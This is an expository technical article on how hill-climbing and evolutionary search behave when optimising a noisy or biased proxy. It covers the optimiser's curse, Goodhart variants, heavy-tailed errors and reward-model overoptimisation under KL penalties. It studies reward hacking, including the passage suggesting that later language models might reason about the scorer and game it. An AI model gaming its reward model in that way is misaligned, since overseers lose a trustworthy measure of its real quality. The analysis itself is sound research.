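# Optimising against a noisy, imperfect proxy: how hill-climbing and population search differ

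## The proxy, its kinds of error and the search methods compared

Black-box optimisation searches for a good candidate using only the score of each candidate tried. Candidates may be aircraft wings, molecules, computer programs or pieces of text. Hill-climbing, the simplest method, keeps one candidate, makes a slightly altered copy, and moves to the copy if it scores at least as well. Evolutionary algorithms work with many candidates at once, favour those with high scores, and produce new ones by altering a candidate at random (mutation) or combining parts of several (crossover).

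The score is often a proxy for the quantity that the designer wants to be high. The proxy is cheaper or faster to obtain, but it contains errors. A search that maximises it will favour candidates whose errors raise their scores, which is one form of Goodhart's law. The amount of damage depends on the kind of error and the search method.

Suppose a designer wants an instruction, a few sentences long, that makes a language model answer technical questions well. Experts could grade the answers, but the search may need to try thousands of instructions, so the designer uses a reward model instead. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a reward model as a neural network that gives each response to a question a real-valued score, with higher scores for better responses. To score an instruction, the designer has the language model write one answer using it and passes that answer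 to the reward model. The language model writes a different answer each time, so the same instruction receives different scores. The reward model is also flawed and may, for example, score long answers too highly.

### Kinds of error in a proxy score

Write V(x) for the true objective, here the real average quality of the answers that instruction x produces, and U(x) for the proxy. At the t-th evaluation of x the search sees

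U_t(x) = V(x) + b(x) + ε_t(x).

The frozen error b(x) is the gap between V(x) and the average score x would receive over infinitely many evaluations, so it is the same every time x is evaluated. The fresh noise ε_t(x) is the rest of the error in each score. It changes with each evaluation and, by definition, averages zero. The table gives invented scores for five instructions. The search can use only the four score columns and what it can compute from them.

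| Instruction | V | b | 1st score | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Answer and give the reason" | 6.0 | 0 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| B: A, plus "check each step" | 6.5 | 0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| C: A with one word replaced by a synonym | 6.0 | +0.9 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| D: A, plus "write at least 500 words" | 5.5 | +2.0 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
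| E: A, plus "write at least 1,000 words" | 5.0 | +3.0 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

Fresh noise puts A ahead of B on the first score, although B is the better instruction. Averaging repeated scores corrects this. It doesn't correct the errors in C, D and E, whose means settle on the wrong values, so the worst of the five instructions ranks first more consistently the more often the designer scores them. The designer can't detect this from the scores alone. To find b(x), the designer needs some measurement of V(x) from outside the proxy, such as an expert's grades for a few answers.

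Researchers in evolutionary computation have long drawn this distinction. In *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, a survey of the field, Jin and Branke (2005) sorted its uncertainties into four classes. Two concern changes in the world. The finished design may deviate from its specification, as when a factory works to loose tolerances, or the objective may change during the search. The other two are errors in the score and correspond to the two error terms above.

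Their first class is noise, from sources such as sensors or randomised simulations. One of their examples is a search over neural-network structures, in which the same structure gets a different score each time because training starts from random weights. Averaging m scores of one candidate takes m times as many evaluations and divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m, so four evaluations halve it and a hundred reduce it to a tenth.

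The other class is approximation, in which the designer replaces a slow or laborious evaluation with a model fitted to data, which the survey calls a meta-model or surrogate. A single three-dimensional simulation of airflow, for example, could take more than ten hours on a high-performance computer of the time. Jin and Branke also mention art design and music composition, where a person has to judge every candidate and soon tires, and where a model of that person's opinions can be used instead. A reward model likewise substitutes for human judgement. They describe a surrogate's error as systematic and, once the model is built, deterministic, and they conclude that resampling cannot reduce it. A search that uses only the surrogate therefore risks converging to the wrong place. Only the true objective can correct the error, so the designer has to decide how many evaluations to run on it and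 how many on the surrogate.

"Systematic" in their sense means that the error has a non-zero mean, and this part of the definition matters less than it seems to. A reward model that adds exactly two points to every answer is wrong everywhere and misleads nobody, because the algorithms compared below use only the order of the scores. What can mislead a search is a difference in error between two candidates. When the search compares x with an altered copy y, it sees

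U(y) − U(x) = [V(y) − V(x)] + [b(y) − b(x)] + [ε(y) − ε(x)],

and everything depends on how the middle bracket behaves for candidates that resemble each other.

Neighbouring candidates may have unrelated frozen errors. Instruction C differs from A by a synonym, yet its score is nearly a point too high, and with another synonym it might have been a point too low. If each candidate's error is an independent draw with standard deviation σ, then b(y) − b(x) has standard deviation σ√2, whether y differs from x in one word or in all of them. Such errors make the surface the search climbs rough, with small false peaks everywhere.

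Instructions can also share an error. The reward model gives too much credit for length, which raises the scores of instructions D and E and would raise the score of any other instruction that produces long answers. Between close neighbours, this error differs only slightly, perhaps by a twentieth of a point for one more sentence. But the difference has the same sign at every step, so forty such steps add two points. A shared error therefore creates a smooth slope in a wrong direction, which is harder to notice than roughness.

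Optimising against even a very simple proxy can produce bad answers. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports preliminary experiments on language models that look up information, trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more reward. Under an exact-match reward, the model drifted towards excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one. *ZeroSearch* therefore uses the F1 score, 2·IN/(PN + RN), where IN is the number of words the answer shares with the reference, PN the number in the answer and RN the number in the reference. If a twenty-word answer contains both words of a two-word reference, it covers the whole reference, so its recall is 1. Its F1 score is only 4/22, or about 0.18, because the extra words increase the denominator.

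*MaskSearch* (2025) describes the same drift under a recall reward. The trained model padded its answers with irrelevant material while its actual performance fell. A length penalty shortened the answers, but the model could then list several possible answers within the permitted length. Both scorers are fixed rules rather than learned models, and a second model judged "actual performance" in *MaskSearch*, so that measure is itself a proxy. Even so, it is clear that one fault in the scorer rewarded a whole family of similar answers.

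### The search methods

Most of the mathematical results concern candidates that are strings of n bits, and the simplest algorithm for them is random local search.

1. Start from a random string x.
2. Copy x and flip one bit of the copy, picked at random.
3. If the copy scores at least as well as x, it replaces x.
4. Go back to step 2.

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, or (1+1) EA, is a hill-climber despite its name. It changes only step 2, flipping each bit of the copy independently with probability 1/n. One bit flips on average, but Lehre and Oliveto (2017) calculate in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* that about 37% of copies are unchanged, about 37% differ in one bit and about 18% in two. Since any number of bits may flip, the algorithm can in principle reach any string from any other in one step. Random local search flips only one bit at a time, so it can never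 leave a local optimum, a string whose one-bit neighbours all score worse.

The numbers in the name count parents and offspring. In each round, a (1+λ) EA makes λ mutated copies of the parent x and replaces x with the best-scoring copy if that copy scores at least as well. A (1,λ) EA always replaces x with the best-scoring copy, even when it is worse. The plus means that parents compete with their offspring, and the comma means that only offspring survive. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) gives pseudocode for both algorithms, which differ in a single line.

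The practical gap narrows as λ grows, because at least one copy is more likely to be identical to the parent. With ten copies and a mutation rate of 1/n, the chance that all ten differ from the parent is only about 1%. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Doerr and Neumann, 2020) also describes a version with several parents, the (μ+1) EA, which keeps μ strings, adds a mutated copy of one of them, and then deletes the worst of the μ+1.

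Genetic algorithms add crossover. *Level-Based Analysis of Genetic Algorithms and Other Search Processes* (Corus, Dang and colleagues, 2014) analyses a version that leaves the selection rule open. With tournament selection, a common choice, this version runs as follows.

1. Fill a population with λ random strings.
2. Draw two members at random and take the better-scoring one as the first parent. Find the second parent in the same way.
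3. With probability p_c, cross the two parents over. Otherwise continue with the first parent alone.
4. Mutate the result and place it in the next population.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the next population has λ members, then discard the old population.

Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, so bits on which the parents agree stay the same. One-point crossover cuts both parents at the same position and joins the front of one to the back of the other.

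Tournaments need not be strict. *Algorithms Inspired by Nature* (2019) gives a probabilistic form in which candidate i beats candidate j with probability 1/(1 + exp((f_j − f_i)/T)), where f is the score. A larger T lets the lower-scoring candidate win more often, and a candidate that leads by exactly T wins 73% of the time. Fresh noise has a similar effect on a strict tournament, since the worse candidate sometimes gets the higher score by luck.

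Some genetic algorithms let parents compete with their offspring instead of discarding them, including the (μ+λ) form studied in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014). The paired-crossover EA uses only selection and uniform crossover, with no mutation.

Between rounds, the compact genetic algorithm stores a probability for each bit, p_1 to p_n, instead of a set of candidates. Each probability starts at 1/2. In each round, the algorithm generates two strings by setting bit i to one with probability p_i, then scores both. Wherever the strings differ, it moves p_i by 1/K towards the winner's bit. For example, if 1101 beats 1000, p_2 and p_4 rise by 1/K. A large K reduces the effect of each comparison, much as a large population does. The univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA) also samples strings from per-bit probabilities, but it generates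 many in each round, keeps the better-scoring ones, and sets each probability from the proportion of ones at that bit among them. Both methods are estimation-of-distribution algorithms.

Elitism, the rule that the search never discards the best-scoring candidate so far, cuts across the division between hill-climbing and population search.

| Algorithm | What it keeps between rounds | Elitist |
|---|---|---|
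| Random local search | one string | yes |
| (1+1) EA | one string | yes |
| (1+λ) EA | one string | yes |
| (1,λ) EA | one string | no |
| (μ+1) EA | μ strings | yes |
| Genetic algorithm as in the steps above | λ strings | no |
| Compact genetic algorithm | n probabilities | no |

Fresh noise complicates the "yes" entries. If the algorithm stores a parent's first score, and that score is too high by chance, it can prevent any offspring from replacing the parent for a long time. Antipov and colleagues therefore have the (1+λ) EA score the parent again in each round. The parent then survives only as long as it keeps winning, but a worse string may replace a good one. With frozen error, rescoring gives the same number, so a candidate whose error raises its score keeps that advantage permanently.

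### Test problems and runtime results

OneMax counts the ones in a string, OneMax(x) = x_1 + … + x_n. LeadingOnes counts the ones before the first zero. The string 11010111 has a OneMax value of 6 and a LeadingOnes value of 2. In OneMax every bit contributes on its own, and each string except the optimum has a neighbour that is better by one. In LeadingOnes the value can rise only if the first zero flips, and the bits after it have no effect until then.

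Although the solution to OneMax is plainly a string of ones, the algorithms considered here do not use that information. They behave in the same way when the optimum is any other hidden string and the score counts matching bits. Theorists use such problems because they can follow each step exactly, and the tools they develop often carry over to harder cases. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) repeats OneMax's nickname, the "drosophila of EC", after the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018), in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, defend the practice on these grounds but concede that the insights may not transfer easily to realistic problems. OneMax also suits a study of imperfect proxies because its true objective has no local optima, so when a hill-climber gets stuck on a distorted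 OneMax, the distortion is the cause.

Researchers distort the count of ones in several ways. In *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe (2021) use posterior noise, adding to the count a normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, newly drawn at each evaluation. With n = 100, they test values of σ up to 10, which is ten times the difference a single bit makes.

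Prior noise alters the string before it is scored. If each bit flips with probability q/n, a string with V ones has an average score of V + q(1 − 2V/n). This average is too low near the optimum and too high far from it, but it still rises with V when q is below n/2, so averaging repeated scores restores the right order.

The standard model of frozen error is the rugged OneMax of Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA*. Each string has one fixed error, drawn before the search begins, and the errors of neighbouring strings are unrelated. The model covers the unlucky synonym but not the reward model's excess credit for length.

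A runtime result gives the average number of evaluations an algorithm needs before it first evaluates an optimal string, and how that number grows with n. Runtime is counted in evaluations because they usually take far longer than the rest of the computation. When random local search on OneMax has k zeros left, a random flip hits one of them with probability k/n, so the next improvement takes n/k evaluations on average. Summing these waiting times from k = n/2, where a random string typically starts, down to k = 1 gives a total of order n log n. The (1+1) EA has the same order on OneMax, and both algorithms need order n² on LeadingOnes. Theorists call an algorithm efficient on a problem if its runtime grows like a polynomial in n, and inefficient if it grows exponentially.

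Statements of this kind leave out constant factors. For n = 1,000 the sum above comes to about 6,800 evaluations. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr measured a mean of 7,046 for random local search and 16,755 for the (1+1) EA, which has the same order of growth. Single runs also vary widely. The fastest 2% of the random local search runs finished within about 4,900 evaluations, and the slowest 2% took more than 10,000. Lehre and Oliveto recommend also stating the probability of success within a given time, since a few extremely long runs can dominate an average.

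Expected time to the optimum is also a "very coarse" measure, as *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) puts it, because it reduces a whole run to one number. On LeadingOnes with n = 10,000, Carvalho Pinto and Doerr calculate that random local search is the fastest of four algorithms only for target values from about 9,000 upwards. A variant of the (1+1) EA that avoids evaluating unchanged copies is fastest for every target up to 7,980. The variant is therefore the better choice for someone who has to stop early, even though random local search ranks first by time to the optimum.

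Under noise, too, a polynomial runtime bound rules out exponential growth but guarantees little about a search with a limited budget. Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe compared algorithms on noisy OneMax with n = 100, allowing between roughly 38,000 and 94,000 evaluations depending on the noise. The compact genetic algorithm and a mutation-only population algorithm both have proofs of polynomial runtime, but neither coped within the budget. At the highest noise level, the proven bound for the mutation-only algorithm exceeds n^4.5, which is a billion for n = 100.

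By convention, a runtime result counts the evaluations until the search first visits the optimum, even though the algorithm cannot recognise it. Lehre and Oliveto point out that this is harmless when scores are exact, because the search need only remember the best candidate it has seen. The convention fails when the score is a distorted proxy, because the best-scoring candidate may not be the best one visited. On rugged OneMax, the string of all ones need not have the highest score, so Friedrich and colleagues instead use a target based on the true objective and measure how long an algorithm takes to reach a string with n(1 − ε) ones, for some small fixed ε.

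## Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

A search favours candidates whose errors raise their scores, so the winning score tends to overstate the winner's true value, even when the scorer is right on average about each candidate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) names and describes this effect. The paper is about business decisions, such as how to develop an oil field, but its argument applies whenever someone chooses the option with the highest estimate.

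### The optimiser's curse

"The Optimizer's Curse" gives a simple example with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with an independent normal error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate on its own is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option and trusts its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With four options the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. Extending the calculation gives 2.51 for a hundred options, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. The overstatement keeps growing as options are added, but each further increase of the same size takes many times more options.

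Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs neither normal nor independent errors. Let c be the candidate with the highest score and a the candidate with the highest true value. Then

U(c) − V(c) ≥ U(c) − V(a) ≥ U(a) − V(a).

The left inequality holds because a is truly at least as good as c, and the right one because c scores at least as high as a. The last expression is a's error, which averages zero because the choice of a does not depend on the scores. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more.

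The proof assumes only that each candidate's score is right on average. Fresh noise meets this condition by definition. Frozen error can also meet it if the average is taken over all the reward models that training might have produced, rather than over repeated evaluations by one of them. With fresh noise, the designer can score the winner again and use only the new score, which is right on average because it played no part in the selection. Rescoring doesn't help with frozen error, because the winner gets the same inflated score again.

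The size of the overstatement depends on how close the candidates' true values are. Smith and Winkler also gave the three options true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. A fault in their simulation made the disappointments they first published for this case too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. At Δ = 1, for example, the correct figure is 0.54, but the original article gave 0.22.

| Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
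|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Near-ties are the worst case, and a search that makes small changes produces almost only near-ties. At the highest noise level in Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe's OneMax tests, a one-bit difference gives a Δ of only 0.1.

The best candidate's score is overstated less when candidates share the same errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount d. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate overstates the value by d/2 on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. Shared errors are therefore less of a concern in a single choice among similar candidates than over many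 rounds, where small differences in a shared error can add up.

### How much of a high score is real

Suppose now that true values vary too. Let V be normal across candidates with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the score be U = V + δ, where the total error δ is normal, independent of V, and has mean 0 and variance s². The best estimate of V from U is a straight line through zero with slope Cov(V, U)/Var(U). The covariance is 1 and the variance of U is 1 + s², so

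E[V | U] = U/(1 + s²).

When s = 1, the true value V and the error have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of any score on average. When s = 2, the error has four times the variance of V and accounts for four fifths of the score on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same formula for any means and variances, and describes selection as optimising the true objective and the noise in proportion to their variances.

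The formula is consistent with the assumption that scores are right on average. That assumption concerns the average score of candidates with a given true value, whereas the designer knows a candidate's score and wants the average true value of candidates with that score. Ordinary candidates far outnumber excellent ones, so most of the very high scores belong to fairly good candidates with lucky errors.

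The best of 1,000 candidates scores 3.24·√(1 + s²) on average, and its average true value is that figure divided by 1 + s².

| Standard deviation of error, s | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

As the scorer gets worse, the winning score goes up and the winner's true value goes down. At s = 2, the winner among 1,000 candidates has an average true value slightly below 1.48, the average for the best of nine candidates chosen with exact scores.

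Whether the designer can do better with the same 1,000 evaluations depends on the kind of error. If all the error is fresh, meaning it is redrawn at each evaluation, scoring 100 candidates ten times each and averaging the scores cuts the error variance from 4 to 0.4 and raises the winner's value from 1.45 to 2.12. If all the error is frozen, meaning it is the same each time a candidate is scored, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the winner's value falls to 1.12 because the search tried fewer candidates.

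Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse makes the estimate over-optimistic but does not make the choice bad. He accepts a comparison with the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the costs. When every score has an error of the same size, shrinking the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the highest-scoring candidate is still the best pick. When errors differ in size, the order can change. A candidate that scores 4 with s = 2 has an expected value of 0.8, while one that scores 2 with s = 0.5 has an expected value of 1.6.

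Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start from a prior distribution of true values, update it with the scores by Bayes' rule, and choose the candidate with the highest updated estimate. On average, that candidate's true value is no lower than its estimate. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the distributions. If the designer assumes s = 1 when it is really 2, the updated estimate for the winner of 1,000 is still about 3.6, two and a half times its true value. The spread of scores across several reward models gives some indication of the error, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests a penalty based on that spread.

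### The variants of Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse is one of several ways maximising a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four types.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains error, and selection favours high error as well as high value | An instruction wins through a lucky score |
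| Extremal | The proxy tracks the objective among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones | Longer answers are better up to a page, and the search reaches ten pages |
| Causal | The proxy and the objective go together, but changing one does not change the other | Informative answers tend to be long, so the search pads its answers |
| Adversarial | Another agent games the proxy for its own ends | A paid contributor writes instructions to suit the reward model |

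Regressional effects follow the shrinkage formula, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls them the easiest to overcome, since Bayes' rule corrects for them. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the designer has to extrapolate from ordinary candidates to a region where the relation between proxy and objective may change abruptly.

The two variants also affect the true objective differently as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues note that if the proxy were just a normal V plus independent normal error, the true objective would always rise with the proxy, only more slowly. In their experiments it eventually fell, which they attribute mainly to extremal effects.

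Drawing candidates from a fixed source and keeping the best is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects require an intervention on the proxy, and a search intervenes when it alters its candidates. Hill-climbing and evolutionary search can therefore produce causal effects on their own. For example, a mutation that adds "write at least 500 words" to an instruction makes the answers longer without making them more informative.

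Adversarial effects require a second agent with its own aims. A blind search may find a fault in the scorer and produce a candidate that looks like deliberate gaming, but the search did not aim at the fault, so the extremal variant describes it better. The distinction weakens when a language model writes the candidates, because the model might reason about how the scorer works. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for this but thought it entirely plausible that later systems would do it.

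### Errors with heavy tails

Under the shrinkage formula, stricter selection always finds better candidates, but this depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives results for other distributions.

An error δ has a heavy-tailed distribution if exp(tx)·P(δ > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. This means the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A standard normal error exceeds 10 with probability of about 10⁻²³, but for a heavy-tailed error with P(δ > x) = 1/x³, the probability is one in a thousand. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one is enormous and the other is ordinary. If the quantities are normal, both tend to contribute to the excess.

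Kwa and colleagues model strict selection by keeping only the candidates that score above a threshold t and letting t rise. They prove two opposite results, both of which assume that V and δ are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- **Heavy-tailed error.** The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and its tail must be heavier than that of V by a factor that grows faster than t. The average V of the selected candidates then returns to the average of all candidates, while their scores grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.
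- **Very light-tailed error.** The ratio P(δ > t + 1)/P(δ > t) must go to zero, as it does for normal error, and V must have no upper bound. The average V of the selected candidates then grows without limit.

In the heavy-tailed case, V rises with the score at first, because a moderately high score is still evidence of quality. Beyond some point, a high score is more likely to come from a rare, enormous error, and a still higher score provides almost no further information about V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a matching result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring candidates.

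An exponential error gives a result between these two. If P(δ > x) = exp(−x) and V is standard normal, the average V of the selected candidates approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

Both theorems describe a limit that a search with a finite budget may never get near. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has a quirk, unrelated to V, that adds 20 points to its score, and the scorer is otherwise exact. This error is bounded, so the V of the top-scoring candidate must eventually grow without limit as the number of candidates increases. But that V averages about 2.3 with 100 candidates and only about 0.9 with 3,000, because a group that large almost certainly includes a candidate with the quirk. The average reaches 2.5 only at around 100,000 candidates, when the search can choose among about a hundred with the quirk. In a run of a few thousand evaluations, this bounded error looks just like a heavy-tailed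 one.

Independence may be the harder assumption to satisfy. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and give an example in which selection fails without it even though the errors are light-tailed. The true value V is standard normal. Candidates with V between −1 and 1 receive a normal error of variance 4, and the rest receive exact scores. Every score is right on average, but the highest scores go almost entirely to candidates in the middle range, because only they can have large errors. As selection gets stronger, the V of the selected candidates therefore approaches 1 and does not rise further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but candidates at the top of the range need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. The correction does not affect their point.) A reward model that is least reliable on mediocre answers would behave similarly.

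### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

The tail results bear on a common safeguard in training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a model so that a reward model gives its answers higher scores. Since the reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The trained model π then maximises

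E[U(π)] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as P gives more weight to outputs that are rare under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Picking the best of n answers changes the distribution of outputs, and Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

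With light-tailed rewards, a small divergence from the starting model allows only a small gain in average reward. If rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, raising their average by m requires a divergence of at least m²/2 nats, so raising it by 15 requires more than 110. Heavy tails remove this limit. Suppose the starting model produces an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A new model that scores above 1,000 once in a hundred answers raises the average reward by about 15 with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

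Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any chosen levels of reward and divergence, there is a policy (a way of generating answers) whose average reward is above the first and whose divergence from the starting model is below the second. When the divergence is very small, the policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model, so if the true value V is light-tailed, its average is almost unchanged. This part of the argument assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it normally does in this kind of training, but doesn't require error and true value to be independent.

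The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, in which case V could still improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence fixed. In their informal model, the trained system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the scorer, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the average reward is large, lowering quality frees up more of the fixed divergence than exploiting the scorer less often would, so quality falls back towards its starting level.

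When the error has light tails and is independent of V, weakening the penalty towards zero raises the average V without limit, provided that V has no upper bound and the scores have a continuous distribution. If V and the error are both normally distributed, the best policy has an average V of 1/β and an average error of s²/β. A fraction 1/(1 + s²) of the gain in score is therefore a real gain in V, as in the shrinkage formula.

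To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Most distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

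This is fair evidence against extreme errors in those two models, but it does not rule them out. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless found that the true objective eventually falls, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are dependent.

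### Selection over many rounds

Hill-climbers and evolutionary algorithms select again and again, and each round starts from the results of the last. Animal and plant breeders have a formula for one such round, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S.

The selection differential S is the chosen parents' average score minus the whole population's average. The response R is their offspring's average score minus that same population average. The heritability h² is the share of the variance in scores that parents pass on.

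If the proxy's only error is fresh noise and offspring inherit V, the heritability is 1/(1 + s²), the fraction in the shrinkage formula. With s = 2, the best-scoring parent of 1,000 scores 7.25, but its offspring average 1.45 because they inherit its V and not the noise in its score.

Other errors can pass from parent to offspring.

| Part of the score | In an identical copy | In an altered offspring |
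|---|---|---|
| True value V | the same | similar |
| Fresh noise | drawn anew | drawn anew |
| Frozen error, unrelated between neighbours | the same | drawn anew |
| Shared error | the same | similar |

When the proxy's error is fixed for each candidate but unrelated between neighbouring candidates, it acts much like fresh noise for offspring that differ from their parents, because each one has a new error. The same error persists only in identical copies and in parents that survive the round.

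Shared error is inherited just as V is, and the equation cannot separate the two. The response in V alone is

R_V = S·[Var(V) + Cov(V, b)]/Var(U),

where b is now the shared error. The covariance is negative if the features that the scorer overrates also make candidates worse, as very long answers do. The table compares two invented populations, in which the best-scoring tenth become parents and the fresh noise has variance 2.

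| | Shared error unrelated to V | Shared error higher where V is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of V | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of shared error | 1 | 4 |
| Covariance | 0 | −1.5 |
| Selection differential, S | 3.51 | 3.51 |
| Change in average score per round | +1.75 | +1.75 |
| Change in average V per round | +0.88 | −0.44 |

The scores have a heritability of one half in both populations and rise equally fast. The designer can estimate the fresh noise from the gap between parents' and offspring's scores, but not the shared error. If the variances stayed constant for ten rounds, scores would rise by 17.5 in both searches, but one population would actually have improved by 8.8 and the other would have got worse by 4.4.

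In a real search the variances do change. Selection uses up the variation in the population, and mutation has to replace it. Mutation also tends to lower scores, which the breeder's equation leaves out. In a OneMax string with 90 ones out of 100, flipping each bit with probability 1/100 on average loses 0.9 ones and gains 0.1, so a copy scores 0.8 lower than its parent. Selection has to recover that much in every round before the search makes any progress.

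Heavy noise, redrawn at each evaluation, can stop a search from improving. Suppose the noise on OneMax has standard deviation 10, and the best-scoring of 1,000 mutated copies always replaces the parent. The true value V has a variance of about 1 among the copies, so heritability is about 0.01. The winner scores about 33 points above the average copy but is truly better by only about 0.3. Mutation loses more than that on average, so the search loses roughly half a one per round. Uniform crossover avoids this loss because the expected number of ones in the offspring equals the average of its two parents.

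## Hill-climbing when each evaluation is noisy

A hill-climber chooses between only two candidates at a time, so fresh noise affects it in a simple way. For example, random local search on OneMax can score the parent again in every round, so that no lucky score lasts. Each altered copy's true score is one higher or one lower than the parent's, but the search compares two measured scores that each contain a new error.

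If the two errors differ by more than one point in the wrong direction, the climber rejects a better copy or accepts a worse one. Rejecting a better copy only wastes a round, but accepting a worse one undoes earlier progress. Accepting a worse copy becomes more likely as the string improves, because more of the possible flips turn a one into a zero.

### Where the climber stalls

*Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (Liu, Fairbank and colleagues, 2016) analyses this process for normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The figures below are illustrative calculations for a string of 100 bits, based on the paper's formulas.

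The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2. A comparison goes wrong when this difference outweighs the true difference of 1, which happens with probability w = 0.24. If the string has i ones, a random flip hits a zero with probability (n − i)/n and a one with probability i/n. The average change in the number of ones per round is therefore

(1 − w)·(n − i)/n − w·i/n = (1 − w) − i/n.

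This is positive when i is below n(1 − w), which is 76 for n = 100, and negative when i is above it. A climber that starts with 50 ones has about 75 on average after 300 rounds, and the average then stops rising. The count fluctuates around 76 with a standard deviation of about 4, so reaching 100 would take more than three trillion rounds on average.

The usual remedy is resampling, which means scoring each candidate m times and comparing the averages. In the next table, the climber starts from 50 ones and rescores both strings m times in every round.

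| Scores averaged, m | Chance of a wrong comparison | Ones at which progress stalls | Average evaluations before first reaching 100 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 76 | 7 trillion |
| 4 | 0.079 | 92.1 | 430,000 |
| 9 | 0.017 | 98.3 | 13,200 |
| 16 | 0.002 | 99.8 | 15,200 |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 99.98 | 22,600 |

Of these five choices, nine scores get the climber to the optimum soonest. But the climber has no way to detect the optimum, and it may leave again. In the long run, it spends 18% of its rounds there with nine scores and 79% with sixteen. A designer who stops the search at an arbitrary moment therefore has a reason to use more than nine.

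The best number of scores to average also changes during the climb. At 50 ones, half of all flips are improvements, and the climber gains about eight times as much per evaluation with single scores as with averages of sixteen. From about 70 ones, averaging four scores gives more progress per evaluation than using one. Starting with few scores and adding more as improvements become rare therefore uses fewer evaluations.

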